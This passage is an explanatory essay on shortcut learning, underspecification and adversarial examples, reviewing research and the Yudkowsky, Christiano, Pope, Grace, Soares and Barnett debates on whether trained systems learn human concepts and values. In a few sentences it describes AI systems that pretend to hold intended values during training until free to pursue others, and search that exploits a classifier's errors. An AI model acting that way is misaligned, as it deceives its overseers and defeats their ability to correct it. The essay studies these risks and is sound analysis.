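A classifier that uses a shortcut doesn't show that several rules fit its training data equally well, because the shortcut may have been part of the best-scoring rule available. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) distinguish these two situations in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They cite a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied on the ink doctors draw around suspicious spots. The doctors may have known things that the photograph doesn't show, so a network that ignored the ink might have scored worse. In other cases, which they call underspecification, many rules score equally well, perhaps including the intended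 one, and arbitrary details of training determine which one a network learns.

To look for it, they trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image network, on ImageNet. The copies had the same design, training photographs and training procedure, and differed only in the random seed, a number that sets chance details such as a network's starting values. The researchers checked that the copies scored about the same on ImageNet's ordinary test, then tested them on strongly distorted versions of the test pictures and on ObjectNet, a collection of pictures of familiar objects in varied settings and arrangements. The standard deviation in the table measures how far a copy's accuracy typically was from the average.

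| Test pictures | Average accuracy | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, unaltered | 75.9% | 0.1 points |
| ImageNet, brightness changed | 60.7% | 0.3 points |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% | 0.2 points |
| ImageNet, pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 points |
| ImageNet, motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 points |
| ImageNet, contrast changed | 9.1% | 0.8 points |

The copies' scores differed over twenty times as much on pixelated pictures as on ordinary ones, and a copy's score on ordinary pictures was a poor predictor of its score on pixelated ones. The copies also disagreed on individual pictures more than their average scores suggest. Two copies gave different answers for about 25% of ordinary ImageNet pictures of the kinds of object in ObjectNet, and for 51% of the ObjectNet pictures.

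This result demonstrates the premise of the 2008 argument with measurements. Yudkowsky had invented two classifications to make his point, whereas D'Amour and colleagues produced fifty real classifiers that scored nearly the same on the usual test but disagreed about unfamiliar pictures. No one could have told from the training data or the test score which of the fifty they had.

The numbers also limit what the premise can explain. Every copy's accuracy fell from about 76% to about 20% on pixelated pictures, and changing the seed moved it only a few points around the lower figure. Most of the fall must come from something the copies shared, such as their design or training pictures, or from the detail that pixelation destroys. Changing the seed is a mild intervention, as D'Amour and colleagues point out, so it probably reveals only some of the rules that training could have produced, but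 the experiment doesn't show that the others are much stranger.

Pixelation is also weak evidence about shortcuts, because it degrades a picture without separating a cue from an object. Another of their experiments tested a shortcut directly, using 100 versions of the language model BERT trained to rate how similar two sentences are, again changing only the seeds. On the ordinary test, every version's ratings had a correlation of between 0.87 and 0.90 with people's ratings, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The researchers then tested whether each version rated "a doctor is walking" as closer to "a man is walking" or to "a woman is walking", and did the same for other occupations. In some versions, these associations closely followed the real share of women in each occupation (a correlation of 0.7), and in others they followed it much less (0.3). A version's score on the ordinary test was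 only weakly related to how much it used the stereotype. Training therefore did not prevent models from using the shortcut, as the argument predicts, but it also produced accurate models that used the shortcut much less, so accuracy did not require relying on it heavily.

### The dispute over squiggles

In later arguments about machine learning, Yudkowsky relied on adversarial examples, inputs altered slightly to make a model misclassify them. An attacker with access to the network can make them easily by calculating how a small change to each pixel would affect the network's error, then nudging every pixel in the direction that increases the error. The network may then switch from one confident answer to another, even if people see no difference in the image.

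In 2018 Yudkowsky used them to explain a disagreement with Paul Christiano, who works on making AI systems do what people intend. *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, a 2024 essay by Zack Davis, quotes the central part of the exchange. Networks learn by gradient descent, which makes many small adjustments that each reduce the error on training examples. Yudkowsky expected this to leave "weird squiggles" in whatever a network learns, places where an input looks typical but gets the wrong label. He predicted that no feasible amount of computing power would remove them. He also predicted that by the time people were trying to build general AI with machine learning, nobody would have a competitive method free of squiggles that a powerful intelligence could find.

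Christiano replied that a network probably needs to be larger and to have more data to classify every slightly altered picture correctly than to classify most pictures correctly. He thought adversarial training would probably work with a large enough network and enough data, and he asked whether Yudkowsky wanted to predict the opposite. He also doubted that safety requires reproducing a human boundary exactly. He thought a system has to avoid irreversible disasters, and can do so by keeping a wide margin around anything that might cause one.

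Adversarial training changes what a network minimizes. Write *L*(*x*, *y*) for the network's error on a picture *x* with label *y*. Ordinary training minimizes the average of *L*(*x*, *y*) over the training set. Adversarial training minimizes the average of

max *L*(*x* + *δ*, *y*), taken over all changes *δ* no larger than *ε*.

At each step, an attack searches for the most damaging change within the limit *ε*, and the network learns to give the original label anyway.

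The two predictions could both be true. Christiano's is about small changes to natural pictures, while Yudkowsky's covers any input that a powerful intelligence could find. A network could resist every small change and still misclassify something unlike any photograph, such as a molecular smiley face.

### Training on adversarial examples alone

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that many adversarial examples arise because models learn useful but non-robust features, whereas the word "squiggle" suggests a defect in the learning method. They define a feature as any function *f* that turns a picture *x* into a number, such as a measure of how furry it looks. With two classes, labelled *y* = +1 and *y* = −1, a feature is useful if the average of *y*·*f*(*x*) is above zero, so that it tends to point to the right label. It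 is robust if this average stays above zero after an attacker has made the worst small change to each picture. A useful feature that fails this condition is non-robust. Ordinary training rewards a model for using any useful feature, whether or not people can see it.

Their main experiment tested whether real photographs contain such features:

1. They took a training picture, such as a dog, and chose another class, such as cat.
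2. They altered the picture slightly until an ordinary network classified it as a cat. To a person it still showed a dog.
3. They labelled it "cat", and did the same with the rest of the training set.
4. They trained a new network on these pictures alone and tested it on unaltered pictures with correct labels.

Nearly every label in the new training set would look wrong to a person. In one version, the researchers chose the new class at random, so the visible object didn't predict the label. In the other, they used a fixed rule, under which every dog might be labeled "cat". They used CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes, and a version of ImageNet with nine broad classes.

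| Training set | Accuracy on normal CIFAR-10 pictures | Accuracy on normal ImageNet pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Original pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered pictures, new class chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered pictures, new class chosen by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would score about 10%. The fixed-rule result is more striking, because a network that had learned from the visible objects would label ordinary dogs as cats and score close to zero. The new networks must have learned faint patterns that the alterations had added, and the same patterns must help to identify real cats. In a reverse experiment, the researchers rebuilt the training pictures to keep mainly the features that an adversarially trained network used. A network trained normally on these pictures was much harder to fool.

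Part of this evidence supports the 2008 argument very well. People labelled the photographs by what they could see, and networks learned to use other features that correlated with those labels. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), a philosophical paper, concludes that these features help predict the labels of natural pictures a network has never seen, rather than being the result of fitting noise in one training set. Using them therefore improves a network's score on held-out tests.

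But the result also counts against the idea that gradient descent makes arbitrary mistakes. The faint patterns are real regularities in the pictures, like the clouds in the tank story. If networks err because they use evidence that people don't, their makers may be able to discourage them from using it, and adversarial training is one way to do so.

The explanation doesn't cover every case. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that use no such features. Davis describes an experiment by Justin Gilmer and colleagues in which the data contained no misleading cue. A network had to tell apart points on two concentric spheres, with radii of 1 and 1.3, in a high-dimensional space. After a million training examples, it made no errors on 10 million new points, yet its boundary was wrong in most directions and it misclassified some points on the spheres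 themselves. That is close to what Yudkowsky meant by a squiggle. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) offers another explanation, that networks pack in more features than they have separate units for.

### Pictures that change human judgements

If adversarial training brings a network's categories closer to people's, pictures altered to fool the network should start to affect people too. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo tested this in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (2023). They measured the size of a change to a picture as the square root of the sum of the squared changes in its 150,528 colour values. On this scale, two ImageNet photographs are typically about 130 apart. They adversarially trained networks on changes of up to 1, 3 or 10, then searched for changes of up to 30 that would alter the networks' answers. Random changes of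 that size don't affect what people see.

The researchers showed the altered pictures to 119 people online for a fifth of a second each and asked them to choose among nine categories, such as dog, bird and crab. Changes designed to fool an ordinary network had almost no effect. With changes of size 30 designed against the network trained with a limit of 3, people chose a category other than the original about 90% of the time. When the changes targeted a particular new category, people chose it about 60% of the time, compared with 11% expected from guessing. Blending in a photograph from the target category, within the same size limit, did not shift people's choices to that category.

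The result is good evidence that adversarial training moved the network towards human categories, since a search that used only the network found changes that people noticed too. But people typically needed a change about twice as large as the network did to be misled equally often, so many changes still fool the network and not people, as Gaziv and colleagues acknowledge. They also worked mainly with one network design and with broad animal categories, which are far easier to tell apart than a human smile and a good imitation of one.

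### Davis's reading and the replies to it

Davis took the result as a clue that ironing out the squiggles may be feasible. He thought that non-robust features and the geometry of high-dimensional spaces explain most adversarial examples, and that better and perhaps more expensive training could fix them. He said that he was not an expert and that it might be too early to decide between Yudkowsky and Christiano. He also shared part of Yudkowsky's worry. He wrote that a function that evaluates nearly all natural inputs correctly is still unsafe if a system uses it to guide an enormous search through unnatural ones.

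In the comments, one reader objected that adversarial training treats symptoms by making a network rely less on particular features. The same reader pointed out that it requires a defined set of permitted attacks, which nobody can write for a superintelligence that may rearrange the world. It also requires correct labels for the altered inputs. Researchers assume that a slightly altered photograph of a dog still shows a dog, but they have no similar rule for deciding which unfamiliar situations remain good ones. Asking people for each label would be slow, and people may have adversarial examples of their own. Gaziv and colleagues' experiment supports this last point, since it makes human judgement look less dependable as a standard even as it brings the network closer to it.

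Another reader doubted that the categories people care about have boundaries neat enough for any classifier to learn robustly. Whether a business plan will be profitable, for example, may depend on tiny details whose effects grow. One reply was that a complicated boundary can still be learnable, and that current tools are at fault if a model that is highly accurate on ordinary plans fails on an artificial one. The objection seems weaker for smiles than for profits, because people can usually recognize a smile without predicting the future.

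More recent work has not settled the dispute. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, 2025) compared 36 vision models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion pictures. Training on ten times as much data reduced the success of attacks by 3.2% on average, and making the model ten times as large reduced it by 13.4%. Some models trained on carefully selected pictures did better than others trained on far more. The attacks used random changes, masks, edited objects, corruptions and changes of style, but did not search for the worst change to each picture. The study suggests that scale alone improves robustness only slowly, which favours Yudkowsky, but it doesn't test Christiano's prediction, which also assumed adversarial training. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) still treats the problem as open. Squiggles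 have so far lasted, as Yudkowsky expected. Christiano's prediction is harder to judge because he didn't specify how much capacity and data would be enough.

### From one divergence to many

The view is weakest where it moves from finding a divergence to treating divergence as typical or large. One well-documented case proves that a machine may learn something other than the intended concept. But the warning about smiling faces holds only if learned concepts go wrong often and by a wide margin.

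Collections of shortcuts can't show how often this happens, because they include only published failures and don't count the classifiers that researchers checked and found sound. D'Amour and colleagues provide better evidence, since they examined ordinary training methods in several fields and found underspecification in all of them. But the amount varied a great deal. The fifty image networks differed by several points on pixelated pictures and by only a fraction of a point in average accuracy on ObjectNet.

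A search can find an adversarial example near almost any photograph that a network classifies correctly. But a network that mislabels an altered photograph of a cat may still label nearly every cat people will ever see as they would. A molecular smiley face is far from any training photograph, so errors close to photographs don't show how a network would classify it.

Defenders of the view can answer that a powerful optimizer needs only one large divergence, however rare. This is a serious reply, but it holds only if the system the optimizer uses has such a divergence. The Fisher-vector classifier labeled the sports car a horse because of a copyright notice, which is a large divergence, but the deep network barely used that notice.

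## The view that shortcuts come from narrow data and small models

Hibbard expected engineers to build recognizers more accurate than any human, and these would not mistake a molecular smiley face for a person. People who share his optimism can see the documented shortcuts as faults of an early stage in the technology. On this view, a network takes a shortcut because its examples came from too few places, or because it is too small to learn a better rule. As the examples become more varied, each shortcut fails on more of them, while the intended rule keeps working. A larger network can also represent more complicated rules, so it depends less on crude ones. With varied enough data and a large enough network, the network should end up making the distinctions people make.

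Even a capable learner needs the right examples. During the Second World War, the Soviet army trained dogs to attack tanks, using its own tanks for practice. According to *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, one reason the programme failed was that the dogs sought out Soviet tanks instead of German ones, because they had learned to recognize the fuel. Dogs learn well, but this training did not teach them which side's tanks to attack. The view is therefore strongest as a claim mainly about data and secondarily about model size.

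### Why a tank-style failure is less likely now

Branwen asked whether a network built with the methods of 2017 could make the mistake in the tank story and classify photographs by brightness alone. He thought it possible but much less likely than in the 1960s, partly because of how engineers prepare pictures. They usually standardize the pixel values, which removes most differences in overall brightness. They also shift, crop, flip, tint, brighten or darken copies of each picture and add them to the training data with the original's label. A network that relied on brightness would get many of these copies wrong.

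These measures work well against brightness because engineers already know that brightness shouldn't matter. They protect less against a cue nobody has thought to vary. In the tank story, for example, sharp shadows would still distinguish sunny days from cloudy ones after an engineer had evened out the brightness.

The network's design and starting point matter too. Convolutional networks tend to detect edges and small geometric patterns, so learning an average over the whole picture is unnatural for them. Engineers with only a few hundred photographs usually start with a network already trained on ImageNet and continue training it on the new pictures, often keeping its early layers fixed. Branwen argues that such a network could not easily discard the shape features it has learned and rely only on brightness.

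One of his own examples shows that this protection is limited. In a 2017 competition to classify photographs of fish, an entrant used a network pretrained on ImageNet. It seemed to solve the problem almost immediately, then failed on the competition's validation pictures. The boat on which a photograph was taken predicted the kind of fish. Knowledge of edges and shapes keeps a network from relying on brightness, but it is as useful for recognizing boats as fish.

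Branwen also expects researchers to catch a brightness detector before anyone relies on it. They can display the patterns that a network's early layers respond to, which for a brightness detector would look like random noise. They can make heatmaps showing which parts of a picture affect the network's answer. When one such tool, Picasso, was tested on a picture of a tank, covering the tank's treads affected the answer, while covering the sky hardly did. Researchers can also ask the network to mark where the tank is, which a brightness detector could only guess. These checks are useful but not foolproof, since Lapuschkin and colleagues at first missed the aeroplane shortcut in their own heatmaps.

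Branwen concludes that a network trained in the normal way is highly unlikely to fail exactly as in the story, or at least to reach users before someone notices the failure. He accepts that biased photo collections sometimes produce networks that fail badly in practice, but he doubts that this is a particularly serious or common problem.

### Cheap tricks and many categories

His most general reason is the number of categories. ImageNet's standard version has a thousand categories and over a million pictures, taken by many people with different cameras in different places. Brightness might separate two categories, but it can't separate a thousand. A network could in principle learn a different trick for each category, but all the categories share the same network, and an ability to recognize parts and shapes helps with all of them. Branwen expects training to gradually replace tricks that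 serve one category with abilities that serve many, and more so as the data and tasks multiply.

This is a good argument against crude cues, but it relies too much on the number of categories. Thomas Dietterich, a machine-learning researcher whom Branwen quotes, once had students photograph insects of 54 classes in vials of alcohol. The vials were boxed by class, and the students worked through one box at a time. The alcohol contained bubbles that differed from day to day. The classifier was surprisingly accurate, but a heatmap showed that it was using the bubbles and ignoring the insects. The same shortcut worked for all 54 classes because the way the students took the photographs had confounded every class with its bubbles. ImageNet is protected by the variety of people and places its pictures come from, and a dataset with many categories can still lack that variety.

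Reliance on image backgrounds is harder to attribute to narrow data, because the networks that Xiao and colleagues tested still relied on backgrounds after training on all of ImageNet. Recognizing scenes helps with many categories, so broad training may strengthen that ability along with object recognition.

### Errors that become training data

Branwen adds that dataset bias tends to limit itself. When a network in use makes a mistake because of a misleading cue, that mistake is a new example in which the cue doesn't match the right label. Including it in the next round of training makes the cue less useful. He expects this to work especially well for systems that keep learning from the results of their own actions.

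But someone or something has to notice the mistake and supply the right label. An X-ray network that relies on hospital markings may seem to work well while it is used in the hospitals that supplied its training scans, and doctors may learn of its mistakes months later or not at all. Other cues may never cause trouble. Dermatologists tend to place a ruler beside a mole that worries them, and one skin-cancer network reportedly learned to treat rulers as a sign of cancer. Branwen doubts that this would reduce its accuracy in practice, since dermatologists are unlikely to stop measuring moles. That seems right for photographs taken in clinics, but less so for those patients take at home.

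Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, apply similar reasoning to language models. They argue that OpenAI's models became far more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5 because the company released models, observed problems and patched them in later versions. The essay, from the AI company Mechanize, replies to a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. The book argues that repeated correction will not work for superintelligent machines, because engineers can test their ideas only on machines too weak to kill everyone, and those ideas must then work the first time on machines that could. Barnett and colleagues answer that there is a wide range between powerless systems and unstoppable ones. They compare the middle of that range to Microsoft, which nobody could easily shut down but which could not take over the world.

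Gradual progress helps only if the worst errors have milder forms that appear earlier. Yudkowsky originally objected to Hibbard that the machine would seem to work, and would generate no counterexamples, until it could manufacture its mannequins. Some warning does seem likely in that case, because a machine rewarded for smiles might learn to fill a screen with pictures of smiling faces long before it could build anything. But it is hard to be confident that every serious error would give such a warning, or that people would draw the right lesson from it.

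### Pope on learned concepts and human values

Quintin Pope, who also works on making AI systems do what people intend, made a broader case in 2023 in reply to a podcast interview with Yudkowsky. He wrote about the values of AI systems and did not discuss classifiers that rely on backgrounds or watermarks, but his argument is relevant to them because it is about how much training data determine what a system learns.

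Yudkowsky had described the space of possible minds as enormous, with all of humanity in one tiny corner. Pope replied that the size of this space is a poor guide to the minds that people will build. He argued that few learning methods work well, and that the successful ones resemble the brain's because they learn mostly by prediction and a little from reward. He added that most of the available training data are human writing. He therefore expected the resulting systems to resemble people, and one another, more than a count of possible minds would suggest. As evidence he cited an ImageNet classifier that researchers had trained by adjusting only 40 quantities in a network with nearly 30 million, and work in which researchers joined parts of separately trained networks.

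These findings are better evidence that networks resemble one another than that they resemble people. All fifty of D'Amour and colleagues' image networks did badly on pixelated pictures, so networks can agree closely and share a weakness. The point about human writing is stronger, though people also took and labelled the photographs from which networks learned shortcuts. In the one result Pope cited that bears directly on shortcuts, language models with less general training relied on shallow heuristics and memorization when learning a new task, while models with more of it drew broader lessons from the same examples.

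On values, Pope argued that developers can instil a tendency more easily when they have many examples of it. Yudkowsky had proposed testing control over an AI by asking it to duplicate a strawberry down to its cells without destroying the world. Pope answered that there are almost no examples of people pursuing that goal, but a great many of people acting on human values. He also expected AI systems to have a concept of human values during training, so that training could draw on it. Natural selection could not draw on a concept of genetic fitness in the same way, because our ancestors had none.

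He also doubted that Hibbard's proposal would work, but denied that Yudkowsky's molecular smiley faces refute it. In his account, rewards shape how a system thinks during training, and their effect depends on which situations the system encountered and what it was thinking at the time. It does not follow that the system will seek whatever would earn the highest reward. This is mainly a reply to the claim about goals, since a recognizer might still count molecular faces as smiles even if a system trained on its scores might never seek them.

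### A reply to the counting argument

The number of concepts that fit a training set matters little if real learners favour a small and fairly human-like subset of them. *And All the Shoggoths Merely Players* points out that almost no possible program speaks fluent English or produces realistic pictures, yet training has found programs that do both.

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, work through an example. They were answering a different counting argument, about AI systems that behave well in training in order to pursue other goals later, but their example fits the one in *Magical Categories* closely. Suppose a network learns to add two numbers of up to four digits. There are 10,000 × 10,000 = 100,000,000 possible pairs and 19,999 possible sums, so the number of ways to assign a sum to every pair is

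19,999^100,000,000.

A training set of 992 problems leaves 19,999^(100,000,000 − 992) assignments of answers to problems that fit it perfectly. A learner that picked one of these at random would solve about one in 20,000 new problems. Real networks trained on 992 such problems learned to solve new ones.

Networks can also represent the bad solutions. Belrose and Pope describe an experiment by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who rewarded networks for failing on held-out examples. These networks were almost perfect on the training set but scored below 53% on the test, where guessing would score 50%. Ordinary training reached 98.5% on the same test, even though bad solutions lay close to the ones it found.

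This answers an argument from the count alone. However, the tests used new examples of the same kind as the training examples, so they rule out memorization and noise but not a shortcut like the weather rule in the tank story. Belrose and Pope also argue that deep learning must favour networks that generalize as people want, since it would otherwise have no economic value. But a classifier that is right in common cases can be valuable even if it is wrong in rare ones.

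A reader of their essay proposed counting the settings of a network's weights instead of the rules it could learn. Many settings can produce the same rule, and simple rules correspond to more settings than complicated ones do, so someone who counts this way will expect networks to generalize. This preserves a form of the counting argument, but the dispute is then about which simple rule a network learns, and a rule that detects cloudy skies may well be simpler than one that detects tanks.

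*Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026) explains why the choice of what to count matters, using the example of a triangle with equal sides whose corners lie on a circle, and a random chord, a straight line joining two points on the circle. The chance that the chord is longer than a side of the triangle is 1/3 if its endpoints are random, 1/2 if one picks a random point along a radius and draws the chord through it at a right angle to the radius, and 1/4 if its midpoint is a random point in the circle. "Random" has no definite meaning until someone specifies the process. The post applies this caution to optimists as well as pessimists, which seems right, because showing that a count proves little doesn't show that learners favour human-like concepts.

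### What the view predicts

If the view is correct, larger networks and networks trained on more varied data should rely less on shortcuts. The shortcuts that remain should mostly come from confounded data, in which the cue tends to occur with the intended feature. Adding a modest number of examples that separate the two should help a great deal. Enlarging the network without adding such examples should help less, and if the two always occur together, it should not help at all unless the network's earlier training already favours the intended feature.

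In the discussion of Belrose and Pope's essay, another reader raised an experiment by Langosco and colleagues that fits the prediction about added examples. A program was trained on a video game in which it had to collect a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level, and it learned to go right. Placing the coin at random in a couple of percent of the training games was enough to fix this. McCoy and colleagues' language models fit the prediction less well, since they learned the word-overlap rule despite some counterexamples.

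Defenders of the view could explain away any remaining shortcut by saying that the training data was still too narrow. To rule out that reply, researchers have to measure in advance how often the cue and the label disagree in the training data. It would be evidence against the view if networks still relied heavily on a cue despite many counterexamples, or if larger networks relied on it more than smaller ones trained on the same varied data.

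### Cases that broad data leave out

Collecting more data helps least with rare cases. A random collection of a million pictures would include about a thousand examples of something that appears in one picture in a thousand, but probably none of something that appears in one in a billion. Even a much larger collection of ordinary photographs would include no examples of an object that nobody has made yet, such as a molecular smiley face.

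Hibbard's defenders can answer that people classify the molecular face correctly without having seen one. A network that represents people and faces well enough might do the same, so the lack of a training example isn't decisive. But this defense depends on the network extending its concept correctly to new cases, and the breadth of its data is only indirect evidence that it will.

Another answer is that a network doesn't need to match people everywhere. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* (2025) observes that image models classify pictures in somewhat inhuman ways, as adversarial examples show, but may be reliable enough for practical use even outside their training distribution. It suggests that the same might be true of AI systems with alien motivations, but also says that relying on such motivations in smarter-than-human systems is extremely dangerous.

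*Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”*, a response to another optimistic essay, objects that success at interpolation (handling cases that lie among the training examples) is weak evidence of success at extrapolation (handling cases beyond them). Its author then qualifies the objection. The author expects that an advanced AI will easily predict what people wanted, but that what it cares about may match their wishes only under the narrow conditions of training. This concedes much of what Hibbard said about recognition and places the danger in the machine's goals.

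## The view that shortcuts are the wrong evidence

Some people on both sides of the argument about AI risk would say that shortcuts are poor evidence about the danger Yudkowsky described. An image classifier only labels images. It has no goals, so if the danger comes from the goals of powerful machines, studying classifiers won't reveal much about it. Pessimists and optimists who reason this way have no reason to change their minds about the danger when they learn that an older classifier relied on watermarks or that a newer one ignores them.

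Nate Soares, who works with Yudkowsky at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, formerly SIAI), briefly stated the pessimistic position in a Twitter reply to an essay that cited how well image models learn human faces as a reason for optimism. He wrote that narrow systems that don't optimize for anything can exist but won't matter.

### Grace's argument from generated faces

Katja Grace's *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022) disputed Yudkowsky's 2009 argument that human values are fragile because leaving out one component can ruin the result. For example, a machine with every human value except a dislike of boredom might fill the future with endless repetitions of one perfect moment.

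Grace thought this showed only that values don't survive the complete removal of a component. It doesn't show much about the smaller errors she would expect from a system trained on many examples. She wrote that human faces could equally be called fragile, because a face without a nose looks wrong, but models trained on photographs of faces don't leave out the nose. She displayed eight computer-generated faces, which she had not picked for quality, and reported that almost none of the faces on the website they came from were obviously malformed. A person listing human values from memory might forget boredom, just as a child drawing a face might forget the nose, but a system that learns from data makes other kinds of mistake.

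Grace also described the problem as the distance between the values people want a machine to have and the ones it learns. She argued that this distance need not be zero for the outcome to be acceptable, since people's values already differ from one another, and that more data should make it smaller. She allowed an exception if training produces a machine that understands its situation and pretends to have the intended values until it is free to act on others. The distance could then be almost any size.

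### The most face-like image

Soares replied that he would be interested when "the allegedly maximally-facelike image looks human". He later said he accepted that AI systems can work out what a face is, but objected that the most face-like thing such a system could produce would not look much like a human face.

Quintin Pope answered that a model's most probable face is ordinary, and that maximizing a classifier's score is a different operation. The difference is easiest to see in the kind of system that made Grace's pictures, which trains two networks against each other. The generator, *G*, turns a list of random numbers *z* into a picture. The discriminator, *D*, is a classifier that scores pictures by how much they look like real photographs, and the generator learns to make pictures that score well. After training, someone could ask for the "most face-like" image in two ways:

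- Choose the most probable list *z* and look at the picture *G*(*z*).
- Search all possible pictures *x* for the one with the highest score *D*(*x*).

The random numbers usually follow a bell curve centred on zero, so the most probable list is all zeros. A participant in the online discussion of Grace's essay tried this list with a generator called StyleGAN2-ADA and got a normal human face. The most probable list of numbers need not give the most probable picture, but using it is a natural reading of the request. The second method has no generator to keep the picture realistic. It changes the pixels in whatever way raises the score, much as an attacker does when making an adversarial example. Several participants expected the result to be grotesque, like the pictures from an earlier program called DeepDream, though one of them said they had not tried the method.

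A score can be accurate on nearly every ordinary input and still be a bad thing to maximize. Suppose the score of an input *x* is *v*(*x*) + *e*(*x*), where *v* is the quality people care about and *e* is the classifier's error. Training keeps *e* small on inputs like the training examples but hardly constrains it elsewhere. A search for the highest score will favour inputs with high quality, but also those with large positive errors. The more inputs it covers, the more likely it is to find one whose error outweighs its poor quality, even if such inputs are too rare for anyone to meet by chance.

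Grace's pictures show that a network can learn a complicated visual concept without losing any major part of it, which many people would have doubted in 2009. They don't show that a classifier's score is safe to maximize, and Soares was right that this is a separate question. But making good faces doesn't require maximizing such a score, as Pope correctly pointed out. When another participant said that people don't use image models that way, a defender of Soares replied that they avoid it because they know it would fail, and that this was Soares's point.

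The two sides still disagree about which operation a powerful AI system would resemble. The same defender argued that someone who wants a very good essay needs a reliable judge of essays, because a language model's single most probable essay is one word, or one word repeated. His opponent answered that some image generators combine a model of realistic pictures with a classifier that steers it, and that a planning system could combine a model of realistic plans with a judge of good ones. He also mentioned that when such planners give the judge more influence, their plans score higher but become less realistic. That looks like a milder form of the failure Soares had in mind. How much it matters depends on how far people push such systems beyond the examples they learned from, and the faces provide no evidence about that.

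Soares's test may also be too strict. One commenter expected that a picture designed to activate a person's own face recognition as strongly as possible would look strange too. If so, a strange result would not show that a machine's concept differs from the human one.

Both sides also overlooked a line in *Magical Categories* that makes the faces less relevant to the original argument. Besides the molecular smiley face, Yudkowsky mentions "a very realistic tiny sculpture of a human face" as something nobody would want to count as a smile. He was worried that a machine would accept an imitation in place of a person, and a machine that made flawless faces could still do that.

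### Knowing and caring

Soares had also objected in passing that people may not know how to aim a machine at a human concept even if the machine has it. Rob Bensinger, another MIRI researcher, had made a similar point about a decade earlier in the essay *The Genie Knows, but Doesn't Care*. He argued that a superintelligent machine would understand what its makers had meant but would act on the goal they had given it.

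The distinction between knowing and caring is sound. MIRI's technical agenda illustrates it with contraceptives. People know that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction, but this knowledge gives them no reason to stop using contraceptives. A commenter on a later essay added that failed predictions correct a machine's false beliefs, but nothing similar corrects its preferences. If caring is the whole difficulty, shortcuts are irrelevant, because they are failures to learn what people meant.

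In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), Matthew Barnett accepted that knowing human values is different from caring about them, but argued that MIRI had also worried about a third task, producing an explicit function that rates outcomes about as people would. He called this value identification or value specification. A machine that only understands human values doesn't provide such a function, because it might lie or stay silent when asked. A function that rates outcomes correctly also doesn't make any machine pursue the good ones.

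Barnett argued that this third task was easier than MIRI had suggested, because GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading language model, usually gave reasonable answers to ethical questions and followed the intention behind an instruction instead of its literal wording. He expected that people would soon be able to ask a successor whether an outcome was good and use its answers as the function, and that these answers would be about as reliable as an ordinary person's judgement. He did not claim that GPT-4 cared about human values.

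Barnett's evidence that MIRI had thought the task hard comes mostly from its own researchers. In a 2016 paper, Soares wrote that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human would be no easy task. In a 2017 talk, he used the scene in Disney's *Fantasia* where Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron and it floods the room. He said the first difficulty was that the broom's objective left out other things Mickey cared about. Barnett also quotes Bensinger's admission that he and Yudkowsky had not expected AI to handle language as well as GPT-3 or GPT-4 so early. In 2010, Yudkowsky had praised a remark that controlling Earth's destiny is only modestly harder than understanding an English sentence.

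Yudkowsky and others replied that they had never thought a superintelligence would have trouble understanding people. Barnett pointed out that this missed his argument, since his essay had said he was not accusing them of that view. Soares came closer to answering him. He restated the argument as the claim that values are easier to extract from human data than he had once thought, which would make it easier to choose something worth optimizing for. He put that part at under a fifth of the alignment problem. He answered, roughly, that a function no better than human judgement would not be good enough to rely on.

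Barnett had anticipated this answer and thought it changed the standard. In an older essay by Yudkowsky about a wish-granting machine, someone wishes for their mother to be farther from a burning building, and the machine grants the wish in a way that harms her. The wish left out judgements that the wisher's own brain could have made. Barnett's reading of that essay is convincing. But a function could match ordinary judgement on the cases people usually consider and still be unreliable as a target for search. Soares may therefore have been right about what safety requires, even if MIRI had once described the problem differently.

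Another commenter thought Barnett used "human values" to mean what people say when asked, while MIRI used it to mean what people would conclude after long reflection with a fuller knowledge of the facts. GPT-4 is good evidence about what people say, but much weaker evidence about what they would conclude on reflection. Barnett treated MIRI's version as an ideal to hope for, since Yudkowsky had elsewhere set a much lower minimum, an AI that isn't almost certain to kill everyone.

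### The passage about communication

The reply that understanding was never the difficulty does not fit *Magical Categories* well. Yudkowsky wrote there that novices think the problem is coercing a machine with its own desires to do what people want, while the real problem is communication, or "transmitting category boundaries". A participant in the discussion of Grace's essay quoted this passage and took it to mean that the machine won't care about the right thing because it won't know what the right thing is. That seems the natural reading, and if it is correct, evidence about what networks learn from examples is relevant, whether that evidence is shortcuts or GPT-4's sensible answers.

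But the same passage refers to the data people can give a machine "during its childhood", and this timing explains much of the confusion. Hibbard's 2001 plan froze the recognizer early, so a superintelligence's understanding would come too late to change it. MIRI's researchers could therefore truthfully say they had always expected a superintelligence to understand people, even though the essay predicted that an early, weak system would not.

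One defender of Yudkowsky distinguished three difficulties. A weak machine may be unable to learn a concept such as happiness. By the time a machine can learn it, people may no longer be able to change the machine's goals. Even if the machine learns the concept in time, nobody may know how to make it the machine's goal. The defender conceded that Yudkowsky had probably been surprised by how well the AI systems of 2022 handled vague human concepts while remaining incompetent at much else. That concession weakens the first difficulty and makes the second look less likely, because these systems learned the concepts while people could still retrain them, but it doesn't address the third. The defender still doubted that such systems understood goodness well enough, partly because people don't fully understand it either.

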